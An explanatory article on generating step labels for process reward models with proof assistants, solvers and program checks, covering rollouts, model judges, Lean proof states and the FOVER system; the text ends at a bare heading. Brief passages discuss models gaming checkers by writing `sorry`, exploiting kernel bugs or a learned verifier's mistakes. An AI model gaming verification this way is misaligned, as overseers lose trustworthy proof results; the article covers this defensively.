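# Labelling reasoning steps automatically with proof assistants, solvers and program checks

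## Step labels and why they are hard to get

Large language models usually solve a problem by writing a series of steps that ends in an answer. Developers train them on grades for either the final answer alone or every step. Step grades carry more information, but human graders are slow and expensive, and the automatic substitutes make many mistakes. Step grades could also come from a symbolic verifier, a program that checks a formal claim by fixed rules. It may be a proof assistant, which checks proofs written in a formal language, a solver, which works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, or an interpreter that runs tests on code. A symbolic verifier can check only what somebody has stated formally, so the approach suits some fields far better than others.

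Suppose the task is to find the smallest prime number greater than 90, and a model writes:

1. Even numbers above 2 are not prime, so the candidates are 91, 93, 95, 97 and so on.
2. 91 is divisible by 3, so it is not prime.
3. 93 is divisible by 3 and 95 is divisible by 5, so neither is prime.
4. 97 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so it is prime, and the answer is 97.

The final answer is right, but step 2 is wrong because 91 is 7 × 13 and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. An outcome label depends only on the final answer, so the whole solution is labelled correct. With step labels, each step is labelled separately, and step 2 is labelled incorrect.

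The labels for steps 3 and 4 depend on convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) label nothing after the first mistake. The stricter first-error rule marks the first failing step and every step after it as incorrect. Both conventions avoid having to decide whether a step is correct when it applies valid algebra to a wrong value of x, a question with no good answer.

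Solutions often reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and outcome labels hide more of these errors as problems get harder. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read solutions from twelve open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and, on two olympiad-level sets, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

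### What step labels are for

Step labels are mainly used to train a process reward model, which takes a problem and a partial solution and gives the latest step a score between 0 and 1. If y is the step's label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and r is the model's score, training minimises −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], summed over the steps. An outcome reward model is trained in the same way, but with one label per solution.

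A reward model can then be used for best-of-N selection, in which a model samples N solutions to one problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A process reward model's step scores must first be combined into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them to estimate the probability that every step is correct. On 500 MATH problems with N = 1,860, their process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote over the answers. The comparison was not clean, because the two reward models were trained on different data. Step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions, labelled by the large process reward model instead of people. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) added the safety argument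 that step labels reward reasoning people have endorsed, while outcome labels may reward bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer.

Step labels can also assign credit during reinforcement learning, in which a model samples solutions and learns to favour those that receive higher rewards. A reward for the final answer does not identify which steps were responsible for the result.

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as widely used. For each problem, the model samples a group of G solutions, and solution i gets a reward rᵢ, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of its text, is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),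 where r stands for all G rewards in the group. With four solutions and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right solutions get +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO uses the group average in place of the separate value model that an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has to train.

In this form every token of a solution shares one advantage, so the false claim about 91 is reinforced as much as the true steps around it. *DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for step rewards. This version normalises all the step rewards in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and every later one. It did better than the outcome version in tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

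### Human annotation

Lightman and colleagues employed people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get the most from the labellers' time, the team favoured solutions that its current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer.

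Even these labels contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of them are wrong, but this figure is rough because its only source is a comment on the dataset's issue tracker.

ProcessBench gives a better idea of how hard steps are to label. It is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which a model has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics checked each solution with a reference solution to hand, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%. The discarded solutions may well be the hardest ones, which would make the benchmark somewhat easier than the problems it represents.

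Labelling takes longer as the solutions get better. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,860 step labels on answers by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. The labelling, including three rounds of review, took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take more than 200,000 hours.

### Rollouts

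The first widely used automatic method avoids reading the step at all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They give the problem and the steps so far to a language model, the completer, which finishes the solution N times. Each continuation is a rollout. If k of the N rollouts end in the known correct answer, then:

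- soft label = k / N
- hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, otherwise 0

The training data for their reward model used hard labels with N = 8.

In the original Math-Shepherd paper, a language model writes the continuations, and the only check is whether the final answers match. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) incorrectly write in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that Math-Shepherd validates steps with symbolic tools. Their description would fit FOVER, a later system mentioned in the same passage, which takes its labels from the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle.

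To label step 2 of the prime-number solution with this method, the completer receives the first two steps, including the false claim that 91 is divisible by 3, and finishes the solution eight times. If seven rollouts reach 97 and one stops at 93 by mistake, the soft label is 7/8 = 0.875 and the hard label is 1. The false claim then enters the training data as a good step, because 91 is indeed not prime and the wrong reason for rejecting it does no harm later.

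*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wrong step can also be labelled correct because the completer notices the mistake and fixes it later. Conversely, a sound first step on a hard problem gets a 0 if the completer never reaches the right answer from there.

Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4. Accuracy fell as N grew further, since more attempts give a wrong step more chances to lead to a correct answer. On the harder problems of PRM800K, Xie and colleagues tried seven completers, and the hard labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. Some of that disagreement must come from errors in the human labels, but at least part of it came from the rollouts, since agreement rose to as much as 71% when Xie and colleagues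 had a language model discount rollouts that succeeded by correcting the step in question.

A rollout label can still be useful. With step rewards from Math-Shepherd, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with an outcome reward model. But the label estimates the chance of future success, which depends on the model that continues the solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature sometimes uses "process reward model" for models that predict this chance, which blurs the difference between a step's chance of leading to success and its correctness.

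Rollouts also use a lot of computation, because eight per step makes 64 for an eight-step solution. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM, a successor to Math-Shepherd, reduces this with a binary search for the first error. If the completer can still reach the answer from the middle of the solution, the search moves to the later half, and otherwise to the earlier half. Three such tests locate the first error among eight steps. Any such search still needs a known final answer for comparison, which a proof does not have.

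### Judgement by a stronger model

A language model can also judge each step directly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on labels from all three sources and compared them. ProcessBench scores are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracies on solutions with and without an error.

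| Source of labels | Solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The rollout and judge rows use the same solutions, so the difference between them comes from the labels. The human row uses different solutions, but it has the highest average score with less than a third of the data. The order reverses in the last column, best-of-8, where a plain majority vote beat all three at 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts any right answer as a success, so it doesn't penalize a reward model for tolerating bad steps that still lead to one. This is a reason to distrust best-of-N results, including the early ones above, as evidence about step labels.

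Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

Judges have since improved a good deal. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 reached 86.5% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps) when judging single steps. Its score dropped to 70.6% when it had to identify the first error. Weaker judges erred by marking almost every step correct. The best open process reward model in the comparison scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, so Pandit and colleagues have good reason to think that ProcessBench overstates how well verifiers work.

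*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on whole olympiad-level proofs and found balanced accuracies from 76.6% to 87.7%. Results depended heavily on the instructions. One strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3 points, mostly because the model rejected correct proofs. When judges missed an error, they tended either to repeat the flawed argument and approve it, or to supply a missing argument themselves and then pass the proof as complete. On research-level proofs, a judge in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs, and the paper warns that formal-sounding pseudoproofs easily deceive such models.

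A model's step labels are more accurate when it judges each solution several times. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the model the correct answer worked slightly less well than voting, because the model then tended to accept flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that did not. Voting removes random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

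### What a symbolic verifier would have to supply

One line of code can check step 2 of the prime-number solution by dividing 91 by 3, finding a remainder of 1, and marking the step incorrect. This check works without a known answer or a continuation of the solution, and it gives the same result on every run. A useful source of step labels would have to do this for every step, so that it finds where the first error is, not just that there is one.

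Step 4 is harder to label. It is easy to check that 97 is prime, but "the answer is 97" follows only if no number from 91 to 96 is prime, so the verifier needs a list of the earlier statements that the step may use. It also needs a rule for whether that list includes step 2, which reached a true conclusion from a false claim, whereas a human annotator would use judgement.

Somebody also has to translate each step from English into a formal claim before a verifier can check it. If the translation is wrong, the verifier reliably checks a different claim from the one in the step. A step that is valid but doesn't help solve the problem will pass, whereas PRM800K's annotators could mark it neutral.

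## How a formal system decides whether a step is valid

A formal language has a grammar, which determines what counts as a statement, and a semantics, which gives each statement an exact meaning. Propositional logic is the simplest example. Its letters A, B and C stand for statements that are either true or false, and a short rule defines each connective. For example, "A → B" (A implies B) is false when A is true and B is false, and true in the other three cases. English has no comparable rule for "so" or "therefore", which is one reason careful annotators disagree about whether a step is valid.

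Given formal rules, a computer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Premises P entail a conclusion Q if every assignment of true and false to their variables that makes P true also makes Q true. Three variables allow only eight assignments, so a program can try them all.

### Entailment

The premises P entail the conclusion Q exactly when P and not-Q cannot be true together, which logicians call being unsatisfiable. Solvers use this formulation because their basic function is to search for an assignment that satisfies a formula. An assignment that satisfies P and not-Q is a counterexample, since it makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If no such assignment exists, the step is valid.

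Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, the paper that introduced FOVER, give a small example. The premises are A, A → B and B → C, and a model has to show C. It writes:

1. A and A → B, so B.
2. B and A → B, so C.

A → B means the same as "not-A or B", written ¬A ∨ B. For step 1, the solver receives the two premises and the negated conclusion:

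A ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬B

The first part requires A to be true and the last requires B to be false, which makes the middle part false. The formula is unsatisfiable, so step 1 is valid. For step 2 the formula is:

B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C

Any assignment with B true and C false satisfies this formula, so step 2 fails. Yet C follows from the three original premises, and the model's only mistake was citing A → B instead of B → C. With the right citation, the formula becomes B ∧ (¬B ∨ C) ∧ ¬C, which is unsatisfiable, so the step passes.

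The label therefore depends on which premises the verifier gives to the solver. Kamoi and colleagues use the premises stated in the step and require each to come from the problem or an earlier result. A more lenient verifier could supply everything known so far. It would accept step 2 as written, but it would also accept a solution that states C in its first line, because entailment doesn't limit how much reasoning a single step may skip. The strict check is better at judging the argument the model gave, but it is harder to apply to ordinary prose, which seldom cites its premises.

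If the premises contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, because no assignment makes them all true and so there can be no counterexample. In the prime-number solution, step 2 wrongly claims that 91 is divisible by 3. If a verifier adds that claim to its premises alongside the ordinary rules of arithmetic, it will accept "97 is even" as the next step. The verifier has to leave failed claims out of its premises, or at least test whether the premises are still satisfiable.

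Plain propositional logic cannot express divisibility. SMT solvers such as Z3 extend propositional search with built-in theories of integers, arrays and other data. The claim that 91 is divisible by 3 becomes "91 = 3k for some integer k", which has no solution, so the solver refutes it.

### A Lean proof, tactic by tactic

A proof assistant usually checks a written proof instead of searching for counterexamples. A tutorial by ZIB (2024), a Berlin research institute, proves in Lean that the sum of two even integers is even. The theorem takes two integers, a and b, and assumes that each is even. Before the proof begins, Lean displays this proof state, in which `ha` and `hb` are names for the two assumptions:

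```
a b : ℤ
ha : Even a
hb : Even b
⊢ Even (a + b)
```

The line after ⊢ is the goal, and the lines above it are what the proof may use. The author then writes tactics, commands that change the proof state. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a tactic either succeeds and leaves a list of new goals, or fails if it cannot make progress. An empty list completes the proof. ZIB's proof has six tactics:

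| Tactic | New information | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `rw [Even] at *` | a = r + r for some r, and likewise for b | a + b = r + r for some r |
| `let ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha` | hs: a = s + s | unchanged |
| `let ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb` | ht: b = t + t | unchanged |
| `use s + t` | none | a + b = (s + t) + (s + t) |
| `rw [hs, ht]` | none | (s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t) |
| `simp only [←add_assoc, ←two_mul, ←mul_add]` | none | none left |

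The first tactic replaces "even" with its definition. The next two name the numbers that exist by assumption, the fourth supplies s + t as the number needed to prove the goal, and the last two do the algebra.

Lean checks a step by type checking, the method many programming languages use to stop a program from passing text to a function that takes a number. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "a + b = r + r for some r" is a pair of a number and a proof that the equation holds for that number. The tactic `use s + t` supplies the number, and the remaining goal is the type of the missing proof.

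Lean checks a proof in two stages. In the first, elaboration, it runs the tactics and translates the author's text into a much simpler core language, filling in details the author left out. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, elaboration also records the proof states in a side table, the info trees, and keeps a log of error messages. These records make step labels possible. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, split each proof into its tactics and check which ones appear in the error log.

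In the second stage the kernel, a small type checker, checks the finished proof in the core language. Tactics can be large, complicated programs, but a bug in one should not let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. This protection is weaker for step labels than for whole proofs. Kim and Yun treat a tactic that runs without an error as a verified step even when the whole proof fails. A failed attempt contains no finished proof for the kernel to certify, so those labels depend on elaboration, which uses much more code than the kernel.

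### Placeholders, axioms and kernel bugs

Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and gives a warning rather than an error. `sorry` uses an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. Authors can also declare their own axioms, and Lean cannot check whether these are consistent. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives an example in which one line declares a false statement as an axiom and a second line proves 2 = 5.

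A labelling system that looks only for error messages would accept a proof that uses `sorry`, so reinforcement learning would reward a model for writing it. The system should therefore count any proof that depends on `sorryAx` or a newly declared axiom as a failure. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier lemmas, and an ordinary proof should show at most three standard axioms. Placeholders are acceptable in parts of a proof that are not being tested, so a system can check one step by putting `sorry` in all the others, as long as the step itself has a complete proof.

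How much more checking a proof needs depends on how hard someone might try to cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to fool the checker, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For these it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, checks it again with the kernel, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one requested.

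The most demanding use of these checks so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland also found that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

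Independent checkers guard against bugs in any one kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to, but wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness. A system that labels millions of steps is unlikely to run several kernels on each, but it could do so for a sample and for any proof that looks suspiciously short.

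### Programs

The semantics of a programming language defines what each instruction does to the program's state, meaning the current values of its variables. An interpreter applies these definitions to one starting state, while a program verifier uses them to reason about all starting states at once.

To check a program, somebody first has to specify what it should do. A precondition describes the inputs that the program must handle. A postcondition describes what must be true of the result when the program finishes. An assertion is a condition at some point inside the program that must hold whenever execution gets there. The Python function below tests for primes in the same way as step 4 of the prime-number solution, by trying 2, 3, 5 and 7 (`n % d` is the remainder when n is divided by d):

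```
def is_prime(n):
    # precondition: n is a whole number and at least 2
    for d in [2, 3, 5, 7]:
        if n != d and n % d == 0:
            return False
    # assertion: none of 2, 3, 5, 7 divides n, except n itself
    return True
    # postcondition: the result is True exactly when n is prime
```

The function gives the right answer for every number from 2 to 120, including 91 and 97, but fails at 121, which is 11 × 11. A test suite of all 119 smaller inputs would miss the mistake.

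A verifier that wants to cover every input asks whether the precondition, the effects of the code and the negation of the postcondition can all hold together. This is the entailment check again, with the program among the premises. For the function above they can, and n = 121 is a counterexample. If the precondition also requires n to be at most 120, they cannot, and the function is correct. (This loop makes at most four passes, so a verifier can write them all out. A loop with no fixed limit needs an additional statement, called a loop invariant.)

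Assertions divide a program into steps that a verifier can label separately. The assertion after the loop is true for every n, including 121, so the loop passes. The next line relies on that assertion to return True. This step fails because a number can have no factor among 2, 3, 5 and 7 and still not be prime.

### Proved, refuted and undecided

A verifier is sound if every step it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid step. An unsound verifier marks some invalid steps as correct, while an incomplete one fails to confirm some valid steps, whose labels then depend on how the system treats unconfirmed steps. A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right yes-or-no answer.

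Propositional logic is decidable, since a program can try every assignment. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition and comparison but without multiplication of variables is also decidable. First-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", has proof systems that are both sound and complete, but it is not decidable. A systematic search will find a proof if the conclusion follows, but may run forever if it doesn't. Arithmetic with both addition and multiplication of whole numbers is also undecidable, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms for it that a computer can list leaves some true statements unprovable.

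Gödel's limit affects few steps in ordinary solutions. A more common problem is that a sentence such as "clearly x > 2" contains no proof, so the verifier has to find one, which is much harder than checking a written proof. Lean also has to work out details that authors leave implicit. The *Quantifiers and Equality* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* notes that one such task, higher-order unification, is undecidable in general, so Lean relies on approximate methods that sometimes fail on correct input.

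A verifier therefore needs three verdicts:

| Verdict | Solver | Lean | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | No counterexample exists | The kernel accepts a proof | A proof covers every permitted input |
| Refuted | The solver finds a counterexample | The kernel accepts a proof of the negation | Some permitted input breaks the specification |
| Undecided | The solver gives up or runs out of time | Neither proof turns up | All tests pass, but there is no proof |

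Lean's `decide` tactic, which tries to settle a statement by calculation, can prove the statement, find it false, or reach no verdict. It proves 2 + 2 ≠ 5 and reports that 1 ≠ 1 is false. Given an unspecified proposition, it reports only that the calculation got stuck.

"Refuted" means different things in the solver and Lean columns. A solver's counterexample shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, though it may still be true, like C in the example above. A Lean proof of the negation shows that the conclusion is false whenever the premises hold.

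A timeout belongs in the third row because it shows only that the check did not finish on this machine within this limit. A faster computer might have accepted the same step. According to the Lean Language Reference, a check that will never end looks the same from outside as a slow one. Kim and Yun stopped checking each proof after 15 seconds and counted unfinished checks as failures. When they tried a limit of 5 seconds, even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it. Counting timeouts as failures penalizes steps that are slow to check, and where the slow steps are also the hard ones, a model learns to avoid them. It is safer to leave undecided steps out of the training data, although the data will then contain fewer hard steps.

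Whether a failed tactic counts as a refutation depends on what the step is. If a model is writing Lean and its tactic produces an error, the step has failed, since a command that doesn't work can't be part of a proof. If the model wrote an English sentence and the verifier is trying tactics to confirm it, the same error leaves the sentence undecided, because another tactic might succeed.

### Validity, truth and usefulness

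A step is valid if its conclusion follows from the premises it uses, whether or not that conclusion is true. In the example with A, B and C, the second step is invalid even though its conclusion does follow from the problem's premises. A valid step can also have a false conclusion. An exchange in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a record of discussions among Lean users, includes a theorem that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes 3 = 4. Lean accepts it and lists no axioms, because 1 = 2 is a declared assumption of the theorem and 3 = 4 follows from it.

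Step 2 of the prime-number solution combines a false claim (91 is divisible by 3), a valid inference (a number this large that is divisible by 3 is not prime) and a true conclusion (91 is not prime) in one sentence. To label the sentence sensibly, a verifier must check the claim and the inference separately and require both to pass.

A valid step may also be useless. Suppose a model proving the theorem about even numbers writes `use s` instead of `use s + t`. Lean correctly accepts the tactic, because a + b would be even if it were equal to s + s. But a is already equal to s + s, so the new goal holds only when b is 0, and no later tactic can prove it for every even b. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, make a similar point about statements that are true in isolation but unusable for the current goal.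 They train a reward model to score how well a proposed step fits the proof state, to help choose which candidates to check formally.

Rollout labels can differ from validity labels in both directions. The tactic `use s` is valid, but a rollout from the state after it would never complete the proof. A rollout from the false claim about 91 can easily reach 97. A disagreement between the two labels therefore does not by itself show that either is wrong.

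### Labelling the steps after an error

Kim and Yun use the first-error rule. Kamoi and colleagues check each step independently, taking the earlier results as given, so a step that reasons correctly from a wrong result counts as correct. A third option would be to mark as incorrect only the failed step and the steps that depend on it. In the prime-number solution, step 3 deals with 93 and 95 without using step 2, but the final answer in step 4 depends on having ruled out 91.

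| Convention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | correct | incorrect | correct | correct |
| First-error rule | correct | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Following the dependencies | correct | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| No labels after the first error | correct | incorrect | none | none |

Kim and Yun argue for the first-error rule by pointing out that a language model writes from left to right, so everything after the first failed tactic continues from an invalid beginning and cannot be part of a valid proof. In their experiments, models trained without the rule mostly did worse. The argument is strongest when each tactic works on the goal left by the one before. It is weaker for a proof with separate cases, because a mistake in the first case doesn't affect the second. In written solutions the rule can be plainly wrong, because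 a model may correct its own mistake. If step 3 had read "in fact 91 is 7 × 13, so it is still not prime", the rule would have marked the correction as incorrect.

The rule also assumes that the error is in the first step that fails. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that the error is often elsewhere, since a bad step can look reasonable given the steps before it and cause a visible failure only later. They check whether the earlier steps support each step and whether it supports the next one. They also prove that checks against earlier steps alone cannot always find the first point at which a two-way check would flag a problem. That result follows almost directly from their definitions, and the checks in their system are a language model's judgements, so it doesn't apply unchanged to symbolic verifiers.

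If a purely deductive argument starts from true premises and reaches a false conclusion, at least one step must be invalid, and a sound verifier will reject it. But solutions also contain choices that the verifier cannot check as deductions. For example, a model may turn a word problem into x + 5 = 12 when it should be x − 5 = 12, and then solve the equation correctly. A verifier that takes the equation as a premise will accept every step, unless somebody has separately formalized the original problem.

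The tactic `use s` is a choice of the same kind. It runs without an error, but later another tactic fails or the proof ends with a goal still open. The first-error rule would then mark a later tactic as the mistake, or find no failed tactic at all. One way to locate the real mistake is to find the first tactic that turned a provable goal into a false one. After `use s`, the values a = 0 and b = 2 refute the new goal, since they make s equal to 0 and the equation becomes 2 = 0. In harder proofs such a counterexample may be hard to find, and the origin of the error then stays undecided too.

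## Labelling steps of formal logic with solvers

The entailment check is easiest to apply when a model writes its reasoning in a formal language, because the steps then need no translation. For example, FOVER, by Kamoi and colleagues, labels formal solutions with Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle, then uses the labels to train a process reward model that judges solutions written in English. The labels are easy to produce and mostly reliable, but it is less certain how much a model learns from them about reasoning in English.

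### From formal problem to reward model

FOVER gives a language model a formal problem and a few worked examples of the required format. The model samples solutions until one has valid syntax, and the verifier then labels each step of that solution.

The logic problems come from FLDx2, a synthetic dataset in which a model has to prove or disprove a hypothesis from a list of facts in first-order logic, or report that the facts are insufficient to do either. In one problem, the hypothesis is ¬B. Fact 6 is ¬BA, where BA is the name of a single statement unrelated to B, and fact 14 is ¬A ∧ ¬B. The model claimed that ¬B follows from fact 6. This step is incorrect because BA can be false while B is true. The hypothesis does follow directly from fact 14.

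The resulting dataset, FOVER-40K, has 40,000 labelled steps:

| Problems | Verifier | Model that wrote the solutions | Steps | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic (FLDx2) | Z3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 50% |
| First-order logic (FLDx2) | Z3 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 50% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Isabelle | Qwen 2.5 7B | 20,000 | 50% |

The even split comes from selection. In a first version of the dataset, described in *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 41% to 44% of the logic steps and 13% to 14% of the mathematics steps were wrong before balancing.

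Labelling takes little computation. Z3 checked all the logic data in under ten minutes in a single process, and Isabelle takes about three seconds per step. The annotators of Hard2Verify took about 16 minutes per step, though their steps were far harder.

In training, the reward model reads the problem, then reads the steps one at a time and answers "correct" or "incorrect" after each. Its score for a step is the probability of "correct" when only those two words are allowed. The loss is the usual cross-entropy for process reward models, summed over the steps. The paper prints it without the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would train the model to give wrong answers. Kamoi and colleagues train only on the last step of each example, so the sum has one term per example.

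*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the resulting reward model is still a learned verifier. Z3 and Isabelle check the steps it is trained on, but it only predicts labels for new steps, and a model trained against its scores could learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Isolating one step in Isabelle

For the mathematics data, Qwen 2.5 7B turns a word problem and a candidate answer into an Isabelle theorem, with the problem's conditions as assumptions and the answer as the statement to prove. Qwen then writes a proof.

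Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so one run cannot label the later steps. Kamoi and colleagues get around this with `sorry`, which Isabelle, like Lean, accepts in place of a proof. They first put `sorry` in every step, which leaves Isabelle to check only the syntax, and discard malformed proofs (for instance those with × where Isabelle expects *). They then run Isabelle once per step, with `sorry` in all the other steps. In a problem about saving up for a wallet, the run for the third step looks like this, with the Isabelle statements put into English:

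```
1. Betty has saved half the price of the wallet     sorry
2. Betty has saved 50                               sorry
3. Her grandparents give twice what her parents do  <proof under test>
4. Her grandparents give 30                         sorry
...
```

Any error must now come from the third step. `sorry` also makes Isabelle accept the earlier statements whether or not they are true, so an earlier mistake does not affect the label.

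Checking each step independently can miss a faulty argument. Suppose the facts are B, B → C and C → A, and the goal is A. A solution could derive C, then assume A and conclude A from it. Each step passes by itself, but the solution has assumed what it had to prove. FOVER-40K leaves out logic problems whose solutions involve assumptions, which also excludes proofs by contradiction. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that a second check on the whole solution would catch the error.

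A theorem can also be a bad translation of its word problem. One theorem in the dataset computes Simon's age in 2010 as his current age plus 2010 − 2022 + 2005, which makes him about 2,000 years old. The last step evaluates that sum as 83, and Isabelle rejects the step. This label is correct for the theorem, and the mistranslation does no harm because the reward model trains on the theorem without the original problem. The mistranslation would matter if someone copied the label back onto an English solution.

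A third problem affects the "incorrect" labels. The steps in the published examples end by calling `simp`, Isabelle's general simplifier, which can fail on a true statement. A step that fails this way is labelled "incorrect" even though its reasoning, which the reward model is asked to judge, may well be valid.

### Results on problems in English

Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on FOVER-40K and compared each with the original model. On ProcessBench they measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 50% for guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect", so it isn't comparable with the F1 scores usually reported for ProcessBench.

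| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 70.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 63.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FOVER | 81.2 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 75.5 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, FOVER | 86.6 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.8 |

These gains are all statistically significant and about as large on olympiad problems as on grade-school ones, even though the training data contained only grade-school mathematics.

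The gains from best-of-7 selection are smaller. A solution's score here is the lowest score among its steps. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the untrained model. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The three tasks from BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) are finding a free time slot, tracking swapped objects and sorting words.

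| Benchmarks | Llama, untrained | Llama, FOVER | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (2) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics (4) | 53.0 | 54.7* | 64.8 | 66.2* |
| Natural language inference (2) | 47.8 | 55.6* | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics (1) | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| BBH (3) | 74.0 | 80.0* | 69.7 | 70.7 |

The improvement on unfamiliar tasks is mostly an improvement in Llama. Qwen gained nothing on natural language inference and one point on BBH.

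A majority vote over the answers, which needs no reward model, does about as well as FOVER. In the first version of the work, Kamoi and colleagues report best-of-5 averages over all twelve benchmarks of 58.8% for the Llama-based FOVER model and 59.2% for the vote. With Qwen, FOVER scored 63.3% and the vote 62.7%.

### Comparison with human and rollout labels

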